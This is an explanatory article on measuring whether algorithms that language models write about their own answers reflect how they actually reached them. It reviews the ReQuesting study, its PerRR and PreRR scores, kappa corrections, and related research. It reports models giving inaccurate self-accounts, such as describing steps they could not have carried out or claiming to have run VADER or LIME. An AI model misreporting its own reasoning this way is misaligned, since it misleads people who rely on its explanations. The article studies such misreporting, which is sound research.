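# How to judge whether an algorithm written by a language model is the one behind its answers

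## What it means for a written algorithm to match a model's reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. People use such models to grade essays, screen payments and suggest diagnoses, and anyone who relies on the answers may want to know how the model reaches them. One way to find out is to ask the model, which will then write out a procedure as numbered steps, an if-then rule or computer code. This procedure is a *written algorithm*, one kind of *self-explanation*, which is any account a model gives of its own answer or behaviour. Testing a written algorithm means finding out whether it describes the process that produced the answers or only gives the same answers.

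Das, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs faithfully generate their layperson-understandable “self”?*, gave models the facts of cases from the Supreme Court of India and asked which statutes applied. In one case, somebody shoots another person in the stomach with a country-made pistol, and the right answer is sections 302 (murder) and 307 (attempted murder) of the Indian Penal Code. After a model answered, they asked it what steps it had followed. One of the lists was roughly: read the facts and pick out the legal issues; identify the area of law; research the relevant statutes, perhaps in a legal database or with a professional's help; decide which of them apply.

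The list is fine as advice to a law student, but it is an odd report of what had just happened, because the experiment, as Das and colleagues describe it, involved no legal database and no professional. They do not claim that the model explicitly uses the algorithm, which leaves open how the list relates to whatever the model did when it named the statutes.

### A second output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The model produced the statutes this way, and later produced the list of steps the same way, when the text also contained the statutes and a question about how it had found them.

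The list is therefore a second output, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it describes how the model produced the first. The model can still draw on internal values it computed for the earlier text, so an accurate report is possible. But a tidy description of how lawyers look up statutes is also a very likely continuation of a question about how someone looked up statutes, and the model could write one using only what it learned from legal textbooks.

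*Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* (Lyu, 2024) also points out that when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, nothing in token-by-token generation forces the answer to come from that reasoning. The reasoning can at least influence the answer, because it is part of the text from which the model computes the answer. An algorithm that the model writes after the answer cannot have influenced that answer, though it can still describe what caused it.

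### Correct, plausible, faithful

The answer is correct if sections 302 and 307 are the right statutes. The explanation is judged separately, on two qualities that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning the model used to reach its answer.

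An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and mistakes it for the model's reasoning. An implausible explanation would make the judge more cautious.

A test of faithfulness should therefore not depend on people's opinions of the explanation or on which answers are right, though people habitually use both. Opinions are not evidence of faithfulness, because anyone who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Correctness is the wrong standard because a model's mistakes have causes too. An algorithm that describes how the model goes wrong is faithful, even if nobody would want to follow it.

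An explanation can also be useful without matching the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

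The way language models are trained gives a particular reason to expect their explanations to be more plausible than faithful. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) point out in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that these models learn from a wide range of human writing and then from human feedback on their replies, and that both teach a model to produce accounts that sound like human reasoning. Neither checks an account against the computation behind the answer. This argument doesn't measure how often self-explanations are wrong, but it does explain why a sensible-looking list, like the one about statutes, is such weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

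Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so for some inputs the two will differ. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers kept refuting explanation methods by finding one such input, which is nearly always possible. They call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of the possible inputs. This approach suits written algorithms, since a few lines of prose cannot capture everything in a network with billions of parameters. But Jacovi and Goldberg left the measure itself for others to work out, and a scale of faithfulness is of little use until we define what it measures.

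### Three claims

Suppose a model writes a much more definite rule than the list above for shootings with a single victim: name section 302 if the victim died and section 307 if the victim survived. Saying that this rule "matches" the model could mean any of three things.

The most modest claim is that the rule and the model have given the same answers so far. Their *agreement* is the share of cases on which their answers match. If they match on thirty-eight of forty cases, for example, their agreement is 95 per cent. The claim covers only the cases already tested, and anyone who can apply the rule can check it.

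A stronger claim is that the rule predicts what the model will do on untried cases, including deliberately altered ones. If a case in which the victim dies is rewritten so that surgeons save her, the rule's answer changes from 302 to 307. If the model still answers 302, the rule is wrong about the model on that case, however well it scored on the forty. Perhaps every fatal case among the forty also mentioned a post-mortem report, and the model was responding to that.

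The strongest claim is that the model follows the same steps as the rule. In this case, that would mean the model determines whether the victim died and names the section because of that result. Successful prediction does not establish this, since two different procedures can return the same answer for every input. Most people who ask a model how it reached its answer want to know its steps, but they can most easily check whether the rule's answers match the model's.

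An algorithm whose steps are truly the model's will predict the model's answers, but only if the steps are definite enough to produce an answer. Some descriptions are too vague to do this, and so too vague to be false. For example, the list that Das and colleagues obtained ends with deciding which statutes apply, which is the whole task.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Philosophers and psychologists debated this difference long before language models existed. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, illustrated it with Danish schoolboys learning English. One school teaches from an old-fashioned grammar modeled on Latin, another from a streamlined modern one. The two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they allow exactly the same infinite set of English sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every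 boy's speech, because both describe it truly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned from it, because guiding, for Quine, is a matter of cause and effect.

Quine added that a rule guides someone's behaviour only if they know the rule and can state it. Being able to state the rule is a reasonable sign of guidance for the schoolboys, who learned English by learning the rules. But a language model can state the Latin-style grammar, the modern one and several others, so its ability to state a rule hardly narrows down which one, if any, it is using. We have to rely on the causal half of Quine's distinction to determine that.

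Quine's real target was the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers follow one particular grammar without being able to state it. Quine considered asking the speakers which grammar they follow, but found this circular. Linguists want a test for which parts of a sentence are the real ones, and they would be asking speakers the very question that they themselves don't yet know how to interpret. Even if all the speakers gave the same answer, that might only show that they use the words of the question in the same way. Similarly, if a model writes the same list of steps twenty times, it may have a stable process behind its answers, or only a stable habit in writing lists of steps.

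Quine accepted talk of unstated rules only if it made a difference somewhere in observable behaviour, beyond the sentences on which the rival grammars already agree. Most philosophers think that Chomsky answered him, but King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky did not.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar distinction for computer models of the mind. In *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), he calls a program *weakly equivalent* to a mental process if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if it also uses the same algorithm, described at the right level of detail.

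Looking up an entry in a table shows the difference. A machine that can fetch the entry directly by its name needs about the same number of steps however long the table is. A machine that has to move along a tape needs more steps as the table grows. Both return the same entry, so they are weakly equivalent, but the difference in how their steps increase shows that they use different algorithms. Pylyshyn considered a match in this growth necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence, and he hoped to detect it in people through reaction times.

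That was his answer to the complaint that psychologists have only behaviour to go on and so can never establish more than weak equivalence. Some behaviour is the output that a theory has to reproduce, and some, such as the time a person takes, is evidence about how that output was produced. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a later philosophical paper, replies that none of this evidence can decide between rival computational models unless the states they postulate correspond to types of brain state, and that mental procedures must therefore be studied together with the brain. For language models, the counterpart of studying the brain is comparatively easy, at least for those who have the model's weights, because they can read and change every internal value.

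Pylyshyn was also willing to use what people say while they solve a problem as evidence of the stages they go through, but he warned that such reports leave stages out and may contain "retrospective rationalizations". The same warning applies to an algorithm that a model writes after giving its answer.

### How coarse a faithful description can be

An algorithm written in ordinary words can faithfully describe a language model's reasoning even though the model contains only numbers and arithmetic on them, with no component labelled "victim died". Similarly, a chess program can look three moves ahead even though the chip running it only switches voltages.

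A high-level description can leave things out and still be faithful, but it can't include something that makes no difference to the answer. The rule about shootings is faithful only if some state of the model, possibly spread across many numbers, differs according to whether the victim died, and the choice between 302 and 307 depends on that state. If such a state exists, the rule is true but coarse. If the model instead relies on the mention of a post-mortem, the rule names a quantity that doesn't affect the answer, and adding detail won't make the rule faithful.

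The size of the steps in a description still matters. Pylyshyn adopts a warning from the psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied people thinking aloud. If the steps are too large, the real problem-solving may happen inside one of them, and the description is superficial even where it is true. If they are too small, each step looks arbitrary because the description no longer shows the plan that explains it. The steps in the list about statutes are too large, and those in a printout of every multiplication in the network would be too small.

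It helps to specify which parts of a written algorithm are supposed to correspond to something in the model. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, distinguishes four degrees of correspondence. In the loosest, only the combined output of the rules counts. In the second, groups of rules correspond to something real in the system. In the third, each rule does, so the number of rules matters, and one might hope to remove one and leave the rest in place. In the strictest, the terms inside each rule also have counterparts.

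Only this last degree requires the system to hold the rule in explicit form, and many systems behave according to rules they don't hold that way. In Pylyshyn's example, human vision interprets images as though it assumed that light usually comes from above, but nobody supposes that the visual system consults a statement of that assumption. The assumption is built into the way it works. Likewise, a model's answers may depend on whether the victim died, even if the model contains nothing like the sentence it writes when asked for its rule. So a written algorithm can be faithful even if the model doesn't hold it in explicit form, provided that whoever vouches for it says which of these degrees they mean.

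### A rule for the task or a reason for one answer

The question in the statute case is also ambiguous. The researchers asked how the model had arrived at *these* statutes, but the list they got back describes a general procedure for the task. It mentions neither the pistol nor the wound, and would work equally well for a tax dispute.

Researchers who study explanation call an account of a single answer *local* and an account of a model's general way of working *global*, as Lyu explains. Either account can be right when the other is wrong. The rule about whether the victim died might describe the model well over hundreds of cases but be wrong about this one, if the case is famous and the model reproduced the sections given in a newspaper report. Or the model might have named section 307 here because of the words "fired at", but rely on something else in most other cases.

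The two claims need different evidence. To support a claim about one answer, one varies that case, for example by changing the weapon, letting the victim die, or removing the words "fired at", and checks how the answer changes. A claim about the task requires many cases, including the kinds on which the rule might fail. A high score over many cases is weak evidence about any one defendant's case, which may be an exception.

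## Asking for the algorithm, running it and scoring the match

A *reproducibility test* measures how often a written algorithm gives the same answers as a model. A tester takes cases that the model has already answered, has an *executor* carry out the algorithm on them, and counts the matching answers. The executor may be a person, a code interpreter, another model, or the model that wrote the algorithm.

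Das and colleagues built their November 2024 study around such a test, which they call ReQuesting, for repeated questioning. They tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Meta's Llama 3 70B, which are now far behind current models, so the scores are little evidence of how well a model can explain itself today. The method is still worth examining closely because anyone who reruns a written algorithm faces the same choices, and the published prompts and scores are detailed enough to show the consequences of those choices.

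### The ReQuesting procedure

The procedure begins with a *task prompt*. For the statute cases, this prompt contained the titles and descriptions of 18 statutes and the facts of one case. The model had to name only the statutes it was very sure applied, in a fixed format that a program could read.

After the model had answered, the researchers sent a follow-up: "What steps did you follow to arrive at these statutes at the end?" They added requests such as "Make these steps more deterministic", so that the result would give the same answers each time somebody ran it, and they refined the wording by hand. Llama's algorithm for the statutes, shortened, was:

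1. Break the facts down into events, actions and circumstances, and note the people, objects and places.
2. Pull out what people did (shooting, assaulting, surrendering), what resulted (injury, death), and which weapons or vehicles they used.
3. Look for statutes whose descriptions mention similar things.
4. Drop the statutes that don't match and rank the rest by relevance.
5. Select the statutes at the top of the ranking.

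This procedure is more definite than Gemini's advice to research the relevant law, but two careful people could still follow it to different statutes, because it doesn't specify how similar a description has to be or how far down the ranking to go. The last step in Gemini's list is to weigh the strength of the evidence and the likelihood of a conviction, but its attached worked example describes this step as unnecessary for identifying statutes.

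In the last stage, Das and colleagues gave each model the statutes and the facts again, along with the algorithm it had written. They told the model that it was a bot that strictly follows steps, and that it must not use any other algorithm. Then they compared the new answers with the original ones. If the two sets are comparable, they count the algorithm as a faithful representation of whatever the model did the first time. This was the main test, but they also had each model run the other's algorithm, and made a small comparison between the steps and a model's spontaneous reasoning.

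The request for "more deterministic" steps is the oddest part of this. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between eliciting an explanation and instructing the model how to produce one. The models in the study had to decide whether two database records described the same thing, such as a book or a camera, and explain the decision. The researchers specified what kind of explanation they wanted but not how the model should work it out. They argue that if they had prescribed a procedure, they would have measured how well the model followed it.

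Asking a model for more deterministic steps is closer to instructing it than to asking how it reached its answers. The model revises its procedure to make it easier to run, but the revision doesn't necessarily describe more accurately how it produced the original answers. If the model had weighed many loose cues at once, a list of more deterministic steps would be a less accurate description.

For the study's two mental health tasks, the researchers also included the model's first answers in the request as examples. These give the model something concrete to explain, but they also let it work out a rule from the answers, as any outsider could, without using any information about how it produced them.

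### Two scores

Das and colleagues score the match in two ways. The first, the *performance reproduction ratio* (PerRR), compares how well the model did the task on each occasion. They measure this with the F1 score, which for a single class of answer, such as "human rights violated", is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of cases the model rightly put in the class, FP the number it wrongly put there, and FN the number it wrongly left out. A perfect score is 1. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If F_task is the macro F1 of the original answers and F_rerun that of the answers given with the algorithm, then

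PerRR = 100 − 100 × |F_task − F_rerun| / F_task

A fall from 0.50 to 0.45 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 both give 90 per cent, because the ratio is meant to measure sameness and an improvement is also a change.

The second score, the *prediction reproduction ratio* (PreRR), compares the answers case by case. It uses the Jaccard overlap of two sets, which is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in the two together. Suppose the model first names sections 302 and 307 for the shooting, and on the rerun names 302, 307 and 149, which covers members of an unlawful assembly. The sets share two items out of three, so the overlap is 0.67. PreRR is the average overlap over all N cases:

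PreRR = (1/N) × Σ |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A is the set of original answers for a case and B the set from the rerun.

When every case has one answer, the overlap is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so PreRR equals the agreement. PreRR is harder to interpret when cases have several statutes, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the cases match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that every case matches by half.

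The two scores can be far apart. An example from Das and colleagues has six cases, each with the answer 1 or 0.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First set of answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second set of answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first set, case 5 is correctly a 1, case 6 is wrongly a 1, and cases 1 and 3 are 0 but should be 1. The F1 for class 1 is 2/(2 + 1 + 2), or 0.4. For class 0, two cases are correctly 0, two are wrongly 0, and one is 1 but should be 0, so the F1 is 4/(4 + 2 + 1), or 0.571. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.486.

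The second set has the same number of errors of each kind, but its false alarm is on case 4 instead of case 6. Its macro F1 is therefore also 0.486, and PerRR is 100 per cent. The two sets still differ on two of the six cases, so PreRR is 0.67.

Of the 64 possible sets of answers to these six cases, 18 have this macro F1. One of the 18 (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) is the opposite of the first set. An algorithm that gave those answers would have a PerRR of 100 per cent even though it disagreed with the model on every case.

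PerRR also requires the tester to know the correct answers, which are irrelevant to faithfulness. It can show that an algorithm does the task about as well as the model did, which may matter to someone who wants to replace the model. Only PreRR helps show whether the algorithm gives the model's own answers. Das and colleagues introduced PreRR because they consider PerRR less reliable when macro F1 is low, as it was on most of their tasks.

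### What the reruns showed

The statute test used 45 case texts. The human rights test used 2,377 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the model had to say whether the facts of each case showed a violation. In the stock tests, the model read tweets about a company from the previous two days and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall. The health tests used Reddit posts. In one, the model sorted posts into five classes, including suicide risk and anxiety, and in the other it chose one of four levels of depression. Das and colleagues don't say how many cases the stock and health tests used.

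The table shows the results for each model rerunning its own algorithm. The PerRR values come from the formula above, and the published value is in brackets where the two differ after rounding.

| Task | Model | Macro F1, original | Macro F1, rerun | PerRR (%) | PreRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | Gemini | 0.291 | 0.297 | 98.1 | 0.519 |
| | Llama | 0.326 | 0.298 | 91.4 | 0.608 |
| Human rights | Gemini | 0.423 | 0.389 | 92.0 | 0.961 |
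| | Llama | 0.411 | 0.428 | 95.9 | 0.961 |
| Apple shares | Gemini | 0.44 | 0.48 | 90.9 | 0.646 |
| | Llama | 0.41 | 0.38 | 92.7 | 0.938 |
| Microsoft shares | Gemini | 0.42 | 0.51 | 78.6 (82) | 0.506 |
| | Llama | 0.41 | 0.37 | 90.2 | 0.502 |
| Google shares | Gemini | 0.45 | 0.46 | 97.8 | 0.546 |
| | Llama | 0.37 | 0.35 | 94.6 | 0.975 |
| Amazon shares | Gemini | 0.47 | 0.49 | 95.7 (95.9) | 0.492 |
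| | Llama | 0.43 | 0.37 | 86.0 | 0.502 |
| Suicide risk | Gemini | 0.636 | 0.576 | 90.5 | 0.617 |
| | Llama | 0.579 | 0.614 | 94.0 (94.3) | 0.701 |
| Depression severity | Gemini | 0.291 | 0.284 | 97.5 | 0.672 |
| | Llama | 0.297 | 0.301 | 98.7 | 0.986 |

The three published values in brackets result from dividing by the rerun score instead of the original. The score rose in each case, so this makes the ratio look better. Only the Microsoft figure changes much. Gemini's macro F1 rose there from 0.42 to 0.51, an increase of 21.4 per cent of the original score but 17.6 per cent of the rerun score.

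Das and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are reasonably faithful because PerRR is high in almost every case, but PreRR is sometimes much lower. When Llama reran its algorithm on Microsoft shares, PerRR was 90.2 per cent, though only half of its rise-or-fall predictions matched its earlier ones, about as many as would match by chance. On depression severity, the two models have almost the same PerRR, yet Gemini changed its answer on about a third of the posts and Llama on about one in seventy.

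A model's agreement can also vary within one kind of task. Llama's predictions matched 97.5 per cent of the time for Google shares and 50.2 per cent for Amazon shares. The human rights result looks the most impressive because it combines high agreement with by far the largest stated number of cases. However, a model that gave nearly every case the same answer would agree with itself that often under any algorithm.

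Das and colleagues take the lower PreRR values as a sign that the models don't reason deterministically about single cases. The values could also be lower because the algorithm misdescribes the model, or because the model's answers vary whether or not it has an algorithm to follow. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, points out that the same model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, and that even deleting a comma can change the answer.

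Running the original task prompt twice would help separate these explanations. If Gemini names the same statutes only half the time without being given any steps, 0.519 is about the best score any algorithm could get. For the health tests, the researchers report that performance hardly changed across several runs, but the six cases show that answers can vary even when performance is steady.

The rerun also changed more than the algorithm. In the human rights test, the original prompt had an instruction to report only the violations Llama was most confident about. The rerun prompt added an instruction to return 0 if Llama was even slightly unsure, "as we dont want false convictions". If Llama then withdrew a finding of a violation, the added instruction may have been the cause rather than the algorithm. Some answers were also missing because Gemini's safety filters blocked some of the tweets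 and mental health posts.

### Steps that the model cannot have carried out

Some of the algorithms contain steps that cannot have taken place. For both health tasks, Gemini's algorithm involves training a machine-learning classifier on labelled posts and checking its accuracy on others before sorting the new post. In the rerun, Gemini was told to reply only with the name of a class. Its answers matched its earlier ones on 62 per cent of the posts in one task and 67 per cent in the other, even though it cannot have reached them by the steps it was supposed to be following.

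The stock algorithm includes a first-person statement that the model used VADER, a program that scores the sentiment of social media posts, although the task prompt offered no such program. In its worked example, which has five tweets and gives recent ones more weight, the overall sentiment is listed as −0.3, but the numbers in the formula come to −0.18. Both values have the same sign and so would lead to the same prediction, but running the calculation would not have produced −0.3.

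The algorithm also omits the one rule we know the model had been given. The researchers had told it in the task prompt that negative sentiment should carry more weight than positive. The algorithm instead weights tweets by how recent they are, which nobody had asked for.

The rerun could not reveal this omission because its prompt repeated the original instructions in full, including the one about negative sentiment, and then added the algorithm. A model that ignored the algorithm and followed the instructions again would have scored well, so a good score on this test gives little information about the steps.

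### Prose or code

An executor that has no other way of doing the task avoids this problem. A Python interpreter has no built-in information about share prices or Indian criminal law, so any match between its output and the model's answers is due to the code. Asking the model for code therefore seems better than asking for prose.

Das and colleagues tried this with the statutes. They had Gemini write its algorithm as a Python program, but then put the program in a prompt and asked Gemini itself to "execute" it. PerRR was 100 per cent and PreRR was 0.612, higher than the 0.519 for the prose version. When they removed the comments from the code, PreRR fell to 0.606. They attributed the drop to losing the explanations in ordinary language, but on 45 cases it amounts to about a quarter of one case.

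An interpreter running the program would have returned an empty list for practically any case. The program's first step searches the statute descriptions for each full line of the facts, word for word. A sentence about one person firing a pistol at another's stomach will not appear in the Indian Penal Code, so the program would discard every statute. Gemini returned statutes that overlapped substantially with its original answers, so it was evidently judging the facts much as before instead of executing the code.

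Some evidence supports using a model to execute the algorithm. *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2024), which Das and colleagues cite, tested three OpenAI models on 30 algorithms and found that they, especially GPT-4, could effectively run programs described in ordinary language. But *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which tested how well 14 models predict a program's output, found that errors generally become more common as the program makes more decisions, except with Gemini. A mismatch may therefore come from an execution error. The model may also produce a match by doing the task its own way instead of following the algorithm.

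Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) ran a cleaner test in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They gave GPT-4, now an old model, a puzzle from a psychology experiment. The player sees examples of coloured shapes, labelled by whether an invented word such as "wudsy" applies to them, and has to work out the rule. GPT-4 saw the examples so far, stated the rule it had inferred, and then labelled a new set of shapes.

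The researchers translated GPT-4's rules into Python, using GPT-3.5 for the first drafts. They checked all the translations for the 34 simpler concepts, which need only "and", "or" and "not", and those for a sample of 16 of the 78 harder ones, which involve comparisons such as "same colour as another object". Then they ran the code on the shapes GPT-4 had labelled. The code's labels matched GPT-4's for 96.3 per cent of the shapes with the simpler concepts and 95.5 per cent in the sample of harder ones.

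These figures are stronger evidence than those for the statutes, because the Python program could not rely on any prior understanding of "wudsy". GPT-4's rules were often wrong. By the last set, it had stated a rule that fitted all the labels for only 44.1 per cent of the simpler concepts and none of the harder ones. For example, it gave "large and blue" when the true rule was "circle and blue". But its own labels largely matched its mistaken rules, which is the kind of match a test of faithfulness should look for.

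The puzzle suits this treatment because every shape comes with its size, colour and form already stated. A court's account of a shooting doesn't set out its facts that way, and no short program can read one and tell whether the victim died. The tester can still have code apply the structure of the rule and ask people or a model only narrow questions of fact, such as "Did the victim die?" This leaves the executor less room to solve the whole problem in its own way. Turning the rule into code also forces somebody to settle what the prose left vague, and if the tester does so rather than the model that wrote it, the algorithm under test is partly the tester's.

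### Free wording or fixed names

A model that explains itself in its own words will phrase the explanation differently each time. It may mention "retirement plans" in one run and "saving for later life" in the next, and a tester has to decide whether these are the same factor before changing it or looking for it in the input. The tester can instead give the model a list of names to choose from.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 ways of asking models to name the three factors that had most influenced a decision. The models had either matched clients with financial advisors or rated how risky a user's prompt was. These lists are simpler than algorithms, but an algorithm also has to name the things it depends on, so the same problem arises.

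The formats differed in small ways, such as whether they asked for numbers, letters or bullet points, whether their tone was neutral, assertive or Socratic, and whether they asked for plain text, a structured data format or step-by-step reasoning. In three of them, the researchers told the model they would evaluate its explanation. The model could name factors freely in twelve of the formats, but in the last it had to choose from a list, which contained the 18 fields of a client's profile in one task and eight categories of risk in the other.

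To isolate the effect of the list, Pawar and colleagues compared this last format with a prompt that differed only in allowing free wording. They sent each input repeatedly and measured what fraction of the three positions in the ranking changed from one run to the next. For the advisors, the fraction was 0.929 with free wording and 0.235 with fixed names. For the risk ratings, it fell from 0.858 to 0.240.

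Part of this improvement comes only from ruling out paraphrases. With free wording, a paraphrase counts as a change even if it refers to the same factor, and fixed names prevent that. The figures don't show how much of the original instability came from paraphrasing. Even with the list, nearly a quarter of the positions changed because the model named different factors or put them in a different order.

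A list also limits the model to naming factors that the researchers thought of. If the model tends to recommend whichever advisor comes first in the prompt, a list of fields from the client's profile won't include that factor, and the model will still name three of the fields. One remedy is to ask the model to answer in its own words first, use the replies to draw up the list, and include a "something else" option.

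Pawar and colleagues say they chose the format for its stability, which is not evidence that the factors are the right ones. When they then tested the factors by changing the inputs, they often found that a factor the model hadn't named mattered more than one it had named.

They also tried four more elaborate prompts, in which the model had to imagine how its decision would change if a factor were different, break the decision into parts before ranking them, combine several attempts, or criticise and revise its first explanation. None of these consistently brought the explanations closer to the measured influence of the factors.

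A stability check can still show that an account is false, though it can't confirm that one is true. Teofili and colleagues had three models score how much each part of a record had contributed to the decision, then asked them to describe in precise, formula-like terms how they had worked out the scores. They collected 20 replies from each model.

ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, an established method that feeds a model many altered versions of an input and fits a simple formula to the changes in its answers. It supplied the equations, but in several replies it described its scores as "illustrative placeholders" or the product of a rule of thumb. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, gave a different method from one record to the next, including measuring overlap in wording and scoring everything zero by default.

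Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same account all 20 times. It wrote that it gave positive scores to fields on which the two records differ and negative scores to fields on which they agree, with larger scores for fields that usually matter more, and that it had not run LIME in full. Teofili and colleagues call this the most transparent of the three accounts. It is certainly the most believable, and it is specific enough that someone could apply the method to the same records and compare the scores. But Teofili and colleagues judged the replies by reading them and did not report such a test.

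The wording of the request matters here too. In the same study, the researchers asked for the scores with three prompts: a bare request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. They then measured how similarly the resulting scores ranked the parts of each record. They used a correlation on which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The values were often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. An algorithm obtained with a single prompt may therefore depend a good deal on that prompt, so it helps to ask in several ways before testing any one version.

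### Before or after the answer

A tester can ask for the answer and the algorithm together, or ask for the algorithm in a later message. Asking for both at once takes one message instead of two, but it may change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* raises this as a general problem with self-explanations, because asking for one can influence the decision being explained.

Loo and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. For the simpler concepts, GPT-4 labelled 98.7 per cent of the shapes in the last quarter of each list correctly when it only had to give labels, but 93.4 per cent when it had to state its rule first. For the harder concepts, accuracy fell from 73.7 to 68.7 per cent. So the labels that matched the stated rules so well were not quite the ones GPT-4 would have given if it had not been asked for a rule.

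Stating the rule first also puts it in the text the model uses to compute its labels. Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation of the close match is that the rule and the labels come from a common representation inside the model. But GPT-4 may also have written down a rule and then followed it, as it would have followed a rule supplied by the user. The rule would then describe how GPT-4 produced those labels, but might not describe how it labels shapes when it doesn't write down a rule first.

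Das and colleagues avoid this by asking for the algorithm in a follow-up question, after the model has given its answers. This order is better for explaining the answers a model gives in ordinary use. The tester collects the answers with the ordinary prompt, then asks for the algorithm and scores it against those answers. If the algorithm has to come first, the tester can at least run the same cases without the request and see how many answers change.

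## Checking what a high agreement score is due to

Suppose a tester runs a model's written algorithm on cases the model has already answered, and 94 per cent of the answers match. The algorithm may describe how the model decides, but the score could be just as high because nearly every case has the same answer, or because the executor ignored the algorithm and did the task in its usual way. It is also hard to judge the score without knowing how often the model matches its own answers when it does the task twice. The tester can check all of this, mostly by running the same cases a few more times.

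### When one answer dominates

Take a model that screens payments and answers "yes" to let one through or "no" to block it. A tester runs its algorithm on 100 payments and gets these counts:

| | Algorithm: yes | Algorithm: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Model: no | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The answers match on 92 + 2 = 94 payments, but a rule that let every payment through would match the model on 95.

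*Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that we would expect if the two sets of answers kept their proportions of "yes" and "no" but were otherwise unrelated:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here both answers would be "yes" by chance in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of cases, and both "no" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent, so p_e is 90.5 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so this algorithm is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The rule that lets everything through has a kappa of exactly 0.

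With so few blocked payments, kappa depends on a few cases. If the model and the algorithm shared three "no" answers instead of two, with the same totals, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.58. The remedy is to find more payments that the model blocks. In a sample with 50 of each kind, an algorithm that matched the model at the same rates as before (92 out of 95 and 2 out of 5) would agree with it on only 68 per cent of payments, but its kappa would still be 0.37.

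The formula for p_e doesn't work when a case can have several answers, as in the statute task. The tester can then estimate chance overlap by shuffling the algorithm's answers among the cases, comparing each case's original answer with the algorithm's answer for some other case, and averaging the overlap. If most of the cases are murders, even the shuffled answers will overlap a lot, and only the overlap above that level is evidence for the algorithm. Das and colleagues report no such baseline for their statute scores of 0.519 and 0.608.

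### The human rights score

On the human rights cases, Gemini's answers with and without its algorithm matched 96.1 per cent of the time, but its original answers had a macro F1 of only 0.423. Das and colleagues don't say how many of the 2,377 cases involved a violation, or how often the models found one, so nobody can calculate kappa from the published figures, though the low F1 gives a clue.

Suppose a model gives every case the same answer and is right for a share p of them. Its F1 is 2p/(1 + p) for the class it always picks and 0 for the other, so its macro F1 is p/(1 + p). It would therefore have matched Gemini's score of 0.423 if about 73 per cent of the cases fell into that class.

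The actual share may not be far from that. The cases come from a collection that Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) assembled from the court's public database for *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*. In their test set of 2,998 cases, 66 per cent involved a violation. They reported a macro F1 of 0.397 for the constant answer on this set and 0.491 for tossing a coin. The four scores for Gemini and Llama, with and without their algorithms, range from 0.389 to 0.428, so they are all close to the constant answer's score and lower than the coin's.

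This makes it likely that each model gave nearly every case the same answer, but it doesn't prove it. If 66 per cent of the 2,377 cases involved violations too, and Gemini's answers were unrelated to the court's findings, its macro F1 would be about 0.42 whether it answered "violation" 97 per cent of the time or only 27 per cent. At 97 per cent, the expected agreement between two such runs would be 94 per cent and kappa would be about 0.34. At 27 per cent, the expected agreement would be 61 per cent and kappa would be an excellent 0.90.

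The runs in which each model used the other's algorithm suggest that both models gave almost every case the same answer. Llama, using Gemini's algorithm, matched 93.8 per cent of Gemini's original answers, and Gemini, using Llama's, matched 95.5 per cent of Llama's. Giving almost every case the same answer would easily produce such close matches, whereas two different models are unlikely to pick out almost the same quarter of the cases as violations, especially if their choices have little to do with the court's. Counting the raw answers could settle this.

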